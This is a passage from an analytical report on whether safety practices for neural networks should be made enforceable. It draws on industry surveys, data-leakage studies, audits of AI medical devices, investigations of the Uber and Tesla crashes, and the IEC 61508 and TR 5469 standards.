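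Many respondents were users of AI rather than developers. In almost a quarter of the computer vision cases, the respondent did not know what type of AI the product contained. Such buyers do not know enough to ask whether the training data resembled the site where the cameras are installed.

The sample probably makes industry look better than it is, since people who have thought about the safety of their systems are more likely to answer a survey about it. Chambers and colleagues say it does not represent all the industries HSE regulates. In March, HSE's *Health and safety updates* (2026) announced another survey, but it asks how engineers and safety professionals use AI tools when making decisions, so it may not show how often developers follow good practice either.

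### What engineers say about their own work

*Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (Babu, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with ten engineers at a carmaker about one practice, keeping training and test data separate. Their teams develop systems that detect objects on the road or watch the people inside the car. All six engineers who worked directly on data and networks knew about leakage between the two sets and had met it themselves, at work or in academic or personal projects. One had pooled the images from several vehicles and split them at random, 70% for training and 30% for validation, so near-identical images could end up in both sets.

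When leakage occurred in industrial projects, the engineers noticed it during a feasibility study or pilot, long before release. One engineer had deliberately reused data because a pilot had too little, and the company never released that model. Skilled engineers can evidently follow this practice without a law.

However, their prevention depended on experience instead of a formal policy. Some engineers grew suspicious when a result looked too good, while others compared images for similarity or used location data to keep pictures of the same place together. The two verification engineers, who check the system, said they had not seen a case in their daily work. The company therefore relied on the people who build the networks to notice their own mistakes. One verification engineer wanted a standard for splitting data.

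Babu and colleagues chose the ten engineers to cover different roles, and three of the five researchers worked for a carmaker. Interviews like these can explain how leakage happens, but not how common it is across the industry.

Researchers have only recently begun to study monitoring after release. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025) presents what it calls the first empirical account of the subject, based on focus groups with 37 practitioners in seven organisations. The resulting model describes what a team needs to record but doesn't show how many teams record it.

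### Leakage in published research

Outsiders have checked for leakage far more often in scientific papers than in products. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023), Kapoor and Narayanan collected reviews of earlier studies and counted 294 papers with leakage in 17 fields. A May 2024 update on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* raises the count to 648 papers in 30 fields.

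The updated list draws on 41 reviews, 20 of which give the number of papers examined. Those 20 reviews cover 1,014 papers in total, and 560 of them (55%) had problems. A single review of legal research accounts for 156 of the 560, but the share is still 48% without that review. Results differ widely even within radiology, where Roberts and colleagues found problems in 16 of 62 papers and Gidwani and colleagues found them in 39 of 50. In both reviews, some papers had not separated training data from test data at all, which Paven's rules had ruled out in 1996.

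These percentages do not apply to machine learning in general. The list contains only reviews that found errors, and reviewers tend to look where they expect trouble. The papers it covers use machine learning to support a scientific claim, which Princeton University distinguishes from product engineering. A company has a stronger reason than a scientist to discover that its test score is too high, because customers will notice if the product performs badly. But companies usually keep their data and code private, so an outsider would have little chance of finding the same mistake in a product.

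Kapoor and Narayanan do not blame the errors on careless individuals, and Narayanan reports several such failures in his own work. They also re-examined four papers that used machine learning to predict civil wars. After they corrected the leakage, the complex models did no better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. The errors were in the code and data, so nobody could have found them by reading the papers. A law that only prohibited leakage would therefore miss many honest mistakes, but a duty to let someone else examine the data might catch them.

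### Audits of medical devices

Researchers can check nearly every AI medical device on the US market, because the regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), lists those it has authorised. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) searched the FDA's public documents for clinical performance studies. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) searched two research databases for papers about each device. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) followed links from the FDA's pages to a public register of clinical trials.

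Europe has no official public list of this kind, so Van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, built their own. They listed radiology products with a CE mark, which a device needs for sale in the European Union, and searched for papers about them. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025) repeated the search three years later in a follow-up with the same title.

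| Audit | Products | Evidence counted | Share of products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windecker and colleagues | 903 in the US, to August 2024 | Clinical study reported in FDA documents | 56% |
| Lin and colleagues | 691 in the US, to July 2023 | Peer-reviewed paper | 39% |
| Abulibdeh and colleagues | 1,357 in the US, to December 2025 | Registered trial linked from an FDA page | 2.5% |
| Van Leeuwen and colleagues | 100 in Europe, 2020 | Peer-reviewed paper | 36% |
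| Antonissen and colleagues | 173 in Europe, March 2023 | Peer-reviewed paper | 66% |

The American figures range from 2.5% to 56% mainly because the researchers counted different things. The search method also matters. Lin and colleagues found papers for 39% of 691 devices, but *Transforming medical device clinical trials with agentic AI* cites a review of 692 devices that found a linked publication for only 1.9%. Presumably that review counted only papers that the official documents cited.

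The small number of trials that Abulibdeh and colleagues found has a similar explanation. They found 34 devices with a linked trial, but Windecker and colleagues had already found 53 prospective or randomised studies when they looked at about 450 fewer devices. The figure in Abulibdeh and colleagues' title, three devices tested for effects on outcomes such as death or readmission to hospital, is therefore best read as a minimum. They accept that missing publications do not prove weak oversight, but point out that doctors and patients cannot use unpublished evidence to judge a device.

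A maker may also have done tests it never published. *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries* explains that manufacturers can give the FDA detailed information about development and validation, but law and confidentiality keep much of it out of the public summaries. European law also requires clinical evidence for each product, but authorities do not publish it.

Windecker and colleagues found that the documents for 218 devices, or 24%, state outright that the maker did no clinical study. These makers may have tested their devices in the laboratory, but they did not show how well the devices worked in clinical use. The lack of clinical studies may matter for safety. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that 7.8% of devices without a clinical study had been recalled, compared with 2.6%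 of those with one.

The studies that exist are often weak or poorly described. Of the 505 that Windecker and colleagues found, 259 did not state their design, 193 were retrospective (using data from past patients), and only 12 were randomised. Fewer than a third gave results by sex, and fewer than a quarter by age. They also tend to be small. Among the devices for which Lin and colleagues found a sample size, the median was 300. A device that made no errors on 300 independent cases could still have a true error rate of almost 1%, because a device with that rate would pass such a test about one time in 20 (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

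*Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring good practice itself. The study used a language model to read 1,227 FDA summaries, and the model's answers on the points below matched human readings in 83% to 97% of sampled cases. The share of summaries that mention tests at more than one site rose from 20% to over 50%, which is an improvement because a network that works at one hospital may fail at another. The share with prospective tests, which collect new data for the purpose, stayed at around 10%. Only 27% mention a test of the clinician and the device together, although the medical principles for good machine learning practice call for one.

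Plans for updates are rarer still. According to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, makers reported a plan for future changes for 16.7% of the 168 devices authorised in 2024. A maker that does not intend to change its network doesn't need such a plan, so not all makers without one are negligent.

Published evidence for European products has grown, but for many of them it came after patients had begun to depend on them. Of the 85 products in both audits, all already on sale in 2020, 39% had a published paper that year and 81% did in 2023. Most of the papers measured only technical performance or accuracy. The share of all products with evidence about the effect on doctors' decisions, patients or costs rose from 18% to 31% by 2023. The share of papers independent of the maker fell from 49% to 45%, which could be chance.

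*Challenges and Recommendations in Regulating AI Medical Devices in the European Union* reports that makers mostly validate devices on data that resemble the training data, so a published test may not be an external one. The 66% figure for Europe therefore overstates how many products have passed a test under unfamiliar conditions.

### Companies that do more than they have to

Some makers go well beyond the minimum. About 97% of the devices that Windecker and colleagues examined reached the market through the American 510(k) route, which is based on equivalence to an existing device and does not generally require clinical testing. Yet more than half of all the devices had a clinical study. The FDA may have asked for some of these studies, so they may not all have been voluntary. Lin and colleagues found ten or more papers for each of 24 devices. In breast screening, Antonissen and colleagues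 single out two large trials, MASAI and PRAIM, as strong evidence from real use, but they have not seen the same effort in most other areas of radiology.

Published safety cases would be better evidence, because they let outsiders check the whole argument and not just a test score. SMIRK's developers published theirs without any law requiring it, which shows that publication is feasible. But they had no sales to protect, so their example is weak evidence of what a manufacturer would disclose about a product it sells against competitors.

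Differences between companies can be very large. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* scored the public documentation of 14 European products in one of the higher risk classes, and the scores ranged from 6.4% to 60.9%. All 14 products were legally on sale.

Money is one reason more companies do not follow the leaders. Prospective trials are slow and expensive, and a company that runs a large one takes on an expense its competitors can avoid. Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that investors in young companies care more about FDA clearance than about proof of benefit to patients, and that insurers and public payers cover cleared devices with or without that proof.

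### Does it help when a regulator asks?

Lin and colleagues found the results of a safety assessment for 27% of devices that used the 510(k) route to American approval. The share was 55% for the De Novo route, which is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk, and two out of three for premarket approval, the strictest route. One would expect this pattern if requirements lead developers to follow good practice. But only 23 devices used the two stricter routes, and the difference may partly reflect fuller public summaries rather than better testing.

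The rate of prospective testing has stayed near 10%, and Li and colleagues suggest this is because the FDA requires such studies mainly for certain classes of device and certain regulatory routes. If they are right, makers seldom do this costly kind of test unless they must. Testing at several sites is a counterexample if makers expanded it without a new legal requirement.

Voluntary guidance has had mixed results. In 2021 the FDA recommended more transparency and closer attention to safety and bias, and the first version of the medical principles appeared that October. Lin and colleagues compared devices cleared before 2021 with those cleared from 2021 onwards.

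| Share of devices with | Before 2021 | From 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Test or validation data online | 1.6% | 28.4% |
| Bias assessment, with results for separate patient groups | 2.5% | 19.3% |
| Results of a safety assessment | 36.8% | 13.4% |
| A peer-reviewed paper | 43.7% | 31.9% |

The first two rows show large gains, although four in five newer devices still had no bias assessment. There may be fewer papers only because researchers had less time to write about recent devices. That does not explain the fall in safety results, because those appear in documents from the time of clearance. Comparing two periods also cannot separate the effect of the FDA's advice from the effects of other changes, including changes in the kinds of device on the market.

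In the same years, Europe's Medical Device Regulation raised the standard of clinical evidence and required closer monitoring after sale. Published evidence became more common, but the number of new radiology products fell from 44 in 2020 to four in 2022. Antonissen and colleagues think both the regulation and a saturated market contributed to the fall. The regulation may not have caused the rise in published evidence, because it requires makers to give evidence to the authorities but doesn't require them to publish it.

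Researchers cannot make a similar comparison for the industries in the British study. HSE says companies must already carry out a risk assessment for any use of AI that affects health and safety at work, but Chambers and colleagues had no public set of assessments to audit and had to ask for volunteers. The medical researchers could count the devices with no clinical study only because the FDA publishes a document about almost every device.

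## What harm has followed when it was neglected?

The United States has a detailed public record of harm involving road vehicles. Two federal agencies examine crashes there. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends changes but cannot order them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets vehicle safety standards, collects crash reports from manufacturers and acts on safety defects.

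Even a carefully built network makes mistakes, so a crash alone is not evidence of neglect. To blame a death on neglect of good practice, investigators must identify a step the developers left out and show that it would probably have changed the outcome. The NTSB came close to meeting this standard in its investigation of a death in Tempe, Arizona.

### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo being tested by Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road. Uber had fitted the car with its own automated driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) uses the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash.

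| Seconds before impact | What the system classified her as | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction, not in the Volvo's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object in turn | Along the next lane and nowhere in turn |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
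| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the Volvo's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the Volvo's path |

The system detected the woman in good time but never classified her as a pedestrian. It predicted an object's path from its class and its past positions. It generally predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane, and it treated an unknown object as stationary. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the earlier positions, so it kept treating the woman as a new object with no history of movement, although its sensors had been following her across the road.

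Errors like the changing classification should be expected from a system built with machine learning, and the NTSB did expect them. Discarding the earlier positions was a separate design choice. The rest of a system can compensate for a network's errors, but this choice made each error worse.

The software also made no allowance for pedestrians intending to cross outside a crosswalk. Uber knew that people did this. Its vehicles had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators routinely met people crossing there or elsewhere outside crosswalks, and its training course included exercises with jaywalkers. A hazard analysis should have turned that knowledge into a software requirement.

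Uber had also restricted emergency braking because it was worried about false alarms, which SMIRK's developers called ghost braking. When the system detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second without alerting the operator. If braking within its limits could no longer prevent the collision after that second, the system sounded an alert and slowed the vehicle gradually, rather than braking hard to make the impact less severe.

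The distances involved show why this mattered. A car travelling at speed v with a constant deceleration a needs a distance of

d = v² / 2a

to stop. When the system recognised the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, the Volvo was travelling at 43.2 mph, or 19.3 metres per second, and was about 22 metres from the woman. Police found that it could brake at about 9 metres per second squared on that road. Its stopping distance was therefore about 19.3² / (2 × 9), or 21 metres. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the Volvo would probably still have hit her, but much more slowly than the 39 mph at which it did.

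The Volvo also had factory-fitted emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two sets of radar used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not give one system priority over the other. Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. Its braking avoided her in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but a British test centre, Thatcham Research, re-created the crash on a track with a dummy and found that a standard Volvo either stopped in time or slowed considerably.

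With the factory braking off and Uber's own braking restricted, safety depended heavily on the operator. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. Uber filmed its operators but rarely reviewed the videos. About five months before the crash, it had cut the crew from two people to one, which let it run more vehicles. People are consistently poor at watching for failures in automation, and they get worse at it as the failures become rarer.

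The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision of operators, the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The misclassification was therefore only one factor in the crash, and several of the missing safeguards were unrelated to how Uber had trained a network.

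No binding rule specifically required those safeguards. NHTSA had invited developers to submit safety self-assessments but neither required nor approved them. Arizona did not require companies to apply before testing with an operator on board. After the crash, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require the self-assessments and evaluate them, and that Arizona have experts review a company's safety plan before granting a permit.

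Uber made most of the technical changes within nine months. It changed its radar frequencies so that Volvo's braking could stay on, kept the earlier positions of reclassified objects, allowed for people crossing anywhere and removed the one-second delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a later version of the software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds ahead and avoided her. The speed of these changes suggests that engineers knew how to make them before the crash. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, though it had reduced its maximum test speed from 45 to 25 mph.

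### Drivers who stopped watching

Tesla sells driver assistance to the public, so its record covers many more vehicles. Its Autopilot system keeps a car in its lane and at a set distance from the car ahead, but the driver must supervise it constantly. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports the agency's review of 956 crashes from early 2018 to August 2023 in which Autopilot was initially thought to have been on.

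| Finding | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Car lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | 0 |
| Driver switched off the steering assistance by accident | 111 | 0 |
| A test version of Tesla's Full Self-Driving was in use | 75 | 1 |
| Another vehicle was at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Autopilot was not fully on, or the crash was unrelated | 81 | 7 |
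| Too little information to decide | 131 | 4 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |
| Total | 956 | 29 |

NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) links 467 crashes, with 54 injuries and 14 deaths, to the defect under investigation. These crashes involved frontal collisions, loss of grip or accidental disengagement. Using all 956 crashes to measure the harm done by Autopilot would more than double NHTSA's count.

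In a typical frontal collision, the car met something that Autopilot could not detect or respond to, and the driver did not react. NHTSA could measure how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of these crashes, and in 59 of them an attentive driver could have seen it for at least five seconds. In the 135 crashes with data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

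NHTSA traced the pattern to a mismatch in Autopilot's design, which made the system easy to switch on and let it do much of the driving but did little to check that the driver was paying attention. The drivers in these crashes had passed Tesla's attention checks. When a driver adjusted the steering by hand, Autopilot resisted and then switched off its steering assistance, which NHTSA thought could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. The competing systems that NHTSA tested paused and then resumed automatically. NHTSA also objected that the name "Autopilot" suggests the driver is not in control.

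The missing practice was therefore a realistic test of the person and the system together. The medical principles for good machine learning practice also require such a test. The operating domain was a problem too, because drivers could use Autopilot on slippery roads even though Tesla advised against it. Better training data might have helped Autopilot recognise more obstacles, but NHTSA's finding of a defect did not depend on that.

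Unlike Uber, Tesla faced an enforceable duty. In December 2023, after discussions with NHTSA, it recalled about two million cars to improve the warnings to drivers. In April 2024, NHTSA closed its investigation and opened another to check whether the remedy worked.

The problem and the general form of a solution were on record more than six years before Tesla's recall. After a driver using Autopilot died in Williston, Florida, in 2016, the NTSB found that inattention and overreliance on automation had contributed to the crash. In 2017, it recommended that six carmakers develop better ways to detect and alert inattentive drivers. All 13 fatal frontal crashes in NHTSA's count happened after that recommendation. Nobody can say how many an earlier rule would have prevented, especially as the effect of the recall itself was uncertain.

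### Poor visibility and a late warning

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) takes over more of the driving than Autopilot, including turns at junctions, but it too requires constant supervision. In mid-2021, Tesla began to drop radar and use cameras alone. It added software to detect when conditions such as glare had reduced what the cameras could see, and to warn the driver. This software is a run-time monitor, but the driver has to act on its warnings.

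NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes involving Tesla's FSD, one of them fatal. In the crashes that investigators reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. Using Tesla's records, investigators found further crashes in which FSD's visibility monitor had missed the impaired view or warned too late. In each of those, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* reported that NHTSA was checking whether six more crashes were related.

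A run-time monitor is most useful when the network it checks is unreliable. If both depend on the same cameras, as they presumably do here, glare or dust can disable them together. Tesla improved the monitor, but began the work only on 28 June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after reporting that crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the improved version might have affected three of the nine crashes.

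This case bears more directly on the design of networks than Tempe or the Autopilot recall. Removing the radar changed the information that FSD received, and good practice would require new tests in glare, fog and dust before release. It is still unclear whether Tesla did enough of them. In July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla for any validation work from before or after the change, the conditions the monitor could not recognise, and all material related to an internal document called "Radar Saves Us" (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). The document's title suggests that someone at Tesla saw a safety benefit in radar. Five years after the change, the regulator was still trying to establish what Tesla had tested, though its request does not show that tests were missing.

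By then more than three million cars were involved, according to E&E News' *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla's 'full self-driving' mode*. A software update can spread a single design decision to a whole fleet.

### Red lights and sudden braking

Driver inattention is a less convincing explanation for another group of incidents. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), into cars that had driven through red lights or entered oncoming lanes. NHTSA counted 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 injuries and no deaths. In some, FSD apparently changed into an opposing lane with so little warning that the driver had hardly any chance to intervene.

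Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA understands that Tesla has since dealt with the problem there. A fix for one junction may not help at others with a similar layout, just as a network trained to pass known test cases may keep its general weakness. However, 44 of the 58 incidents were reported in complaints to NHTSA, which still had to assess the allegations when it opened the investigation.

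Some plausible hazards have produced little recorded harm. NHTSA also investigated complaints that Teslas slowed suddenly at higher speeds with nothing ahead of them. SMIRK's developers had judged that such braking could be fatal. NHTSA closed its investigation in July 2026, partly because the demonstrated hazard was low, but said the closure was not a finding that no defect existed.

A driverless taxi has no driver to correct its mistakes, so its speeding cannot be blamed on poor supervision from behind the wheel. In *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), the regulator NHTSA began to assess a petition about Tesla's fleet of roughly 1,000 robotaxis. The petition involved four incidents and no crashes. It was a request to investigate, and NHTSA had not yet decided whether to grant it.

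### How much of the harm was due to neglect?

Investigators of the 14 deaths involving Autopilot and of the death in Tempe criticised how each company relied on a person to catch the system's mistakes. A sceptic of new rules can fairly object that these were failures of supervision and ordinary software. A law that dealt only with training data and network accuracy would have missed much of what went wrong.

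But good practice also includes hazard analysis and tests with users. A rule covering those steps would have applied to Uber's treatment of jaywalkers and to Tesla's attention checks. These cases are therefore stronger evidence for requiring both steps than for compulsory rules on data sets.

None of these investigations traced a death to wrong labels or to leakage between training and test data, but that is only weak evidence that such mistakes are harmless. A vehicle's records show what the software did in the seconds before a crash, but little about how someone assembled the training data years earlier. An investigator would need the developer's records for that, and a developer that neglects good practice is less likely to have kept them.

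Unlike the crash data, the data on medical devices allow a comparison, because some makers carried out a clinical study and others did not. Ren, Zheng and colleagues found that recalls were three times as common among AI-enabled devices without a study. This is consistent with missing validation leading to faulty products, but the two groups may also differ in the kinds of device they contain. A recall also does not mean that a patient was injured, because a maker may recall a device for a labelling error or an ordinary software fault before it harms anyone. The comparison supports a link between missing studies and recalls, but does not show how many patients a compulsory study would have protected.

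Tempe remains the clearest case because investigators had complete data, a simulation of what Volvo's braking would have done, and an independent track test. They could say what would probably have happened if one specific safeguard had been on. Few crashes are investigated this thoroughly, so good practice would likely have helped in many more cases than have been well explained.

### What the crash data leave out

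The largest crash counts are the hardest to interpret. Since 2021, manufacturers have had to report certain crashes in which driver assistance was on within 30 seconds of impact. Lambert (2026), in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, counted nearly 4,000 reports from Tesla, about 85% of the industry's total. Lambert believes Tesla drivers cover more miles with driver assistance than other manufacturers' customers do. If so, Tesla would have the most crashes even if its system were no more dangerous than others. The monthly count keeps reaching new records, but it would also rise if drivers used the system more.

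The public data include the number of crashes but not the miles driven, as two US senators complained to NHTSA in a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026). Calculating a crash rate requires both. Without mileage, it is difficult for critics to show that a system is unusually dangerous, and equally difficult for outsiders to check a company's claim that its system is safer than human drivers.

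Manufacturers also learn about crashes in different ways. Teslas can send data to the company automatically, while most of the competitors that NHTSA questioned rely mainly on customers to report crashes. This probably inflates Tesla's share, but Tesla's system also misses many crashes. It mostly sends data when an airbag or a similar device has gone off, and airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that US police record. A crash can also destroy the antenna, so Tesla may receive nothing after some of the most severe ones. For these reasons, NHTSA looked at how individual crashes had happened, rather than relying on a simple comparison of numbers, when it found a defect in Autopilot.

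Even an accurate count of incidents can give the wrong impression. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, mentions that Uber's test vehicles had been in 37 incidents, many of them collisions, in the 18 months before the Tempe crash. According to the NTSB, another vehicle hit Uber's in 33 of the 37, a passer-by vandalised Uber's vehicle in two, and Uber's vehicle struck something in only two.

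The apparent cause of a crash can change once investigators have the data. A Tesla crashed into a family's home in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. According to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*, the NTSB found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down. Someone who blamed the system for every crash in which Autopilot was initially on would have included this one.

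Outsiders often cannot make such corrections, because Tesla withholds the details. Lambert found that the company blacks out the crash description in 99.9% of its public reports, and that it also hides the software version and whether the road was within the system's approved area. Ford, General Motors, Honda and Toyota hide almost none of their descriptions. An outsider would need the missing fields to tell a failure of the network from misuse or from driving outside the operating domain.

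Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, described two fatal crashes in which Teslas were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance on, and Tesla had redacted the reasons. In October, Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, reported a similar lack of detail about a car that crossed the strip between carriageways and killed a man. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, added three fatal crashes in November. These reports establish that driver assistance was on, but not that it caused the deaths or that Tesla neglected a particular step.

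Regulators receive more information than the public does, but some of it has been late or incomplete. In August 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into delays in Tesla's crash reports (NHTSA, 2025). Tesla said the delays came from a data collection problem that it had since fixed. In the visibility investigation, Tesla described limits in how it labelled its internal data, which NHTSA thought could have led to under-reporting.

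The reporting order covers only crashes, so it also leaves out near misses. According to a letter from Senator Markey's office, former Tesla employees who labelled video from the company's cars told Reuters about cars that had nearly struck children. In the letter, the office asks NHTSA to collect data on traffic violations, sudden stops and interference with emergency vehicles as well. These events are more common than deaths, so tracking them could reveal a dangerous pattern before anyone is killed.

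Supporters of enforcement can therefore reply that a low count may reflect poor reporting rather than safe products. A lack of recorded injuries is not proof of safety, but this argument cannot establish how many injuries are missing. It supports a more limited measure, a duty to report mileage, near misses and the conditions of each crash. Such a duty would not require agreement on how to build a safe network, and it would supply the evidence needed to judge whether stricter rules are justified.

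## Are the standards ready to be made binding?

A law on how to build a safe neural network seems to need an agreed text, although companies can report crashes without one. Road vehicles already have one, so people who call enforcement premature because no agreed text exists are wrong about that field. They are largely right about aviation and general industry, where the main documents were still drafts in early December 2026.

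### What IEC 61508 covers

The software part of IEC 61508 contains tables that rate techniques for each safety integrity level (SIL). In the 2010 edition, artificial intelligence appears there only as a way to correct faults in a running system. The table makes no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1 and marks it "not recommended" from SIL 2 to SIL 4. A developer may still use it after giving reasons during safety planning and agreeing them with the assessor. The table has no rating for a network that performs the safety function itself, such as detecting pedestrians.

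A joint committee of the two main international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, found the same gap elsewhere. Its technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) said that mature functional safety standards did not deal with AI and that some explicitly prohibited it.

Much of a product that contains a neural network is still ordinary engineering. Assessors can use IEC 61508 to review the processor, machine code, compilers and software libraries that the network depends on. TR 5469, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), identifies the learned weights as the main difficulty, as Nabney and colleagues did in 1997. The existing lifecycle does cover parameters that an engineer sets by hand in a simple formula.

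The missing specification is only one reason the older methods fit badly. In conventional safety software, engineers match each hazard with one or more protective measures and usually design these not to interfere with each other, so they can test each one separately. A team that adds training images to reduce one risk cannot be sure what the network will learn from them, and the images may change how it handles other risks. For example, adding pictures of traffic cones to prevent ghost braking might make the network worse at detecting children.

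Testing has a similar problem. Software engineers base some tests on the description of the task and others on the structure of the program. In ordinary software, parts of the program roughly correspond to parts of the task, so a test of one requirement exercises an identifiable part of the code. A network's weights do not correspond to the task in this way, so a tester could activate every node without learning much about whether the network recognises a cyclist at dusk.

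Ladkin similarly concludes that the techniques in IEC 61508 cannot handle "black box" software, whose inner workings are hard to analyse. He adds that statistical evaluation could help in theory but is still controversial among safety engineers. If a regulator made IEC 61508 compulsory for neural networks without changing it, the law would therefore cover the weights badly, although it would cover the software around them fairly well.

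### The scheme in TR 5469

TR 5469 is intended to show engineers how far they can rely on existing standards. It classifies each AI component by how well existing methods can handle the technology and by what the component does in the system.

A component is Class I if engineers can develop and review it under existing functional safety standards. It is Class II if those standards are not enough but engineers can identify extra methods that reduce the risk sufficiently, and Class III if no such methods are known. One product can contain components of different classes. For example, a C++ library may belong to Class I, while the committee expects the deep learning model that uses it to belong to Class II or III.

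| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, where it can lead to automatic decisions | A detector that triggers the brakes |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, without automatic decisions | A diagnostic aid inside the system |
| B1 | A development tool for a function that can decide automatically | AI that helps engineers design a shutdown function |
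| B2 | A development tool for a function that cannot decide automatically | AI that helps engineers design a warning display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but with an indirect effect on it | AI that changes how often a safety system has to act |
| D | Separated so well that it cannot affect the safety function | AI confined to its own protected software environment |

At Level D, existing standards are enough for any class of AI. At the other levels, a Class II component needs additional requirements suited to its use, and the committee knew of no adequate methods for Class III. The scheme also rules out learning after installation at every level except D.

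SMIRK's pedestrian detector would be at Level A1, because its output can make the car brake without anyone's approval. Its class is harder to decide, because it depends on whether known methods reduce the risk enough, and a maker and a regulator are likely to disagree about that. Class II would mean extra work for the developers, while Class III would leave them with no accepted way to use the detector. The scheme is useful for organising the discussion, but two competent assessors could classify the same network differently.

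The extra methods for Class II, such as checking the data against the hazard analysis, resemble the steps in AMLAS. The committee also describes designs that limit the damage from a wrong output, such as a simpler backup controller, a supervisor that blocks outputs outside safe limits, or several networks that vote.

The committee warns that a human supervisor can add risk as well as reduce it. In its example, a driver does not notice black ice, cannot understand why the automated car is going so slowly, and takes over.

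TR 5469 is purely informative, and a regulator could not turn it into law just by rewording its guidance as requirements. For instance, the amount of test data needed depends on the intended reduction in risk, the needs of training and the complexity of the operating domain, but the main text has no formula for calculating that amount. Someone would first have to decide how much evidence is enough for each use.

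### An objection from flight control

Ladkin has a more basic objection. He reads TR 5469 as dividing an AI system into a model that holds knowledge, which he calls an oracle, and an algorithm that queries the model to produce an output such as a prediction. A network that answers questions about medical scans fits this description, but he argues that an adaptive controller does not.

His main example is the NF-15B, a modified F-15 fighter that NASA flew in the early 2000s. NASA wanted the pilot to be able to fly it normally even if it lost some control surfaces, for example through battle damage. In this kind of adaptive control, a neural network receives the same sensor data as a conventional controller, and its output modifies the commands to the control surfaces. The sensors then measure how the aircraft moves, and those measurements become the next input. Nothing queries the network,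 and it outputs corrections to commands instead of predictions.

Ladkin explains feedback with a textbook cruise control. Let r be the speed the driver has set, y the actual speed, both in miles per hour, and s the slope of the road in per cent. Suppose the throttle setting u affects the speed according to

y = 10(u − 0.5s).

Without feedback, the controller sets u = r/10. The speed is then y = r − 5s, so a 1% slope slows the car by 5 mph. With feedback, the controller responds to the difference between the set speed and the actual speed, u = 100(r − y). Substituting this gives

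y = 1000(r − y) − 5s, and therefore y = (1000r − 5s) / 1001.

The same slope now slows the car by only about 0.005 mph because the throttle responds to the car's actual speed. When a network adjusts such a controller, its errors affect later sensor readings, which feed back into the network. A test on a fixed set of recorded inputs cannot show whether those errors will die out or grow.

Part of Ladkin's objection does not apply to the published report. The passage he quotes differs from the one in the edition that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted, so he was probably quoting a draft. In the published version, the two components are a model and its parameters, and safety depends on both. This is the usual description of a network as a function y = f(x; w), and it fits the NF-15B's network. A prediction is only one example of an output, as Ladkin points out, and a correction to a rudder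 command would be another.

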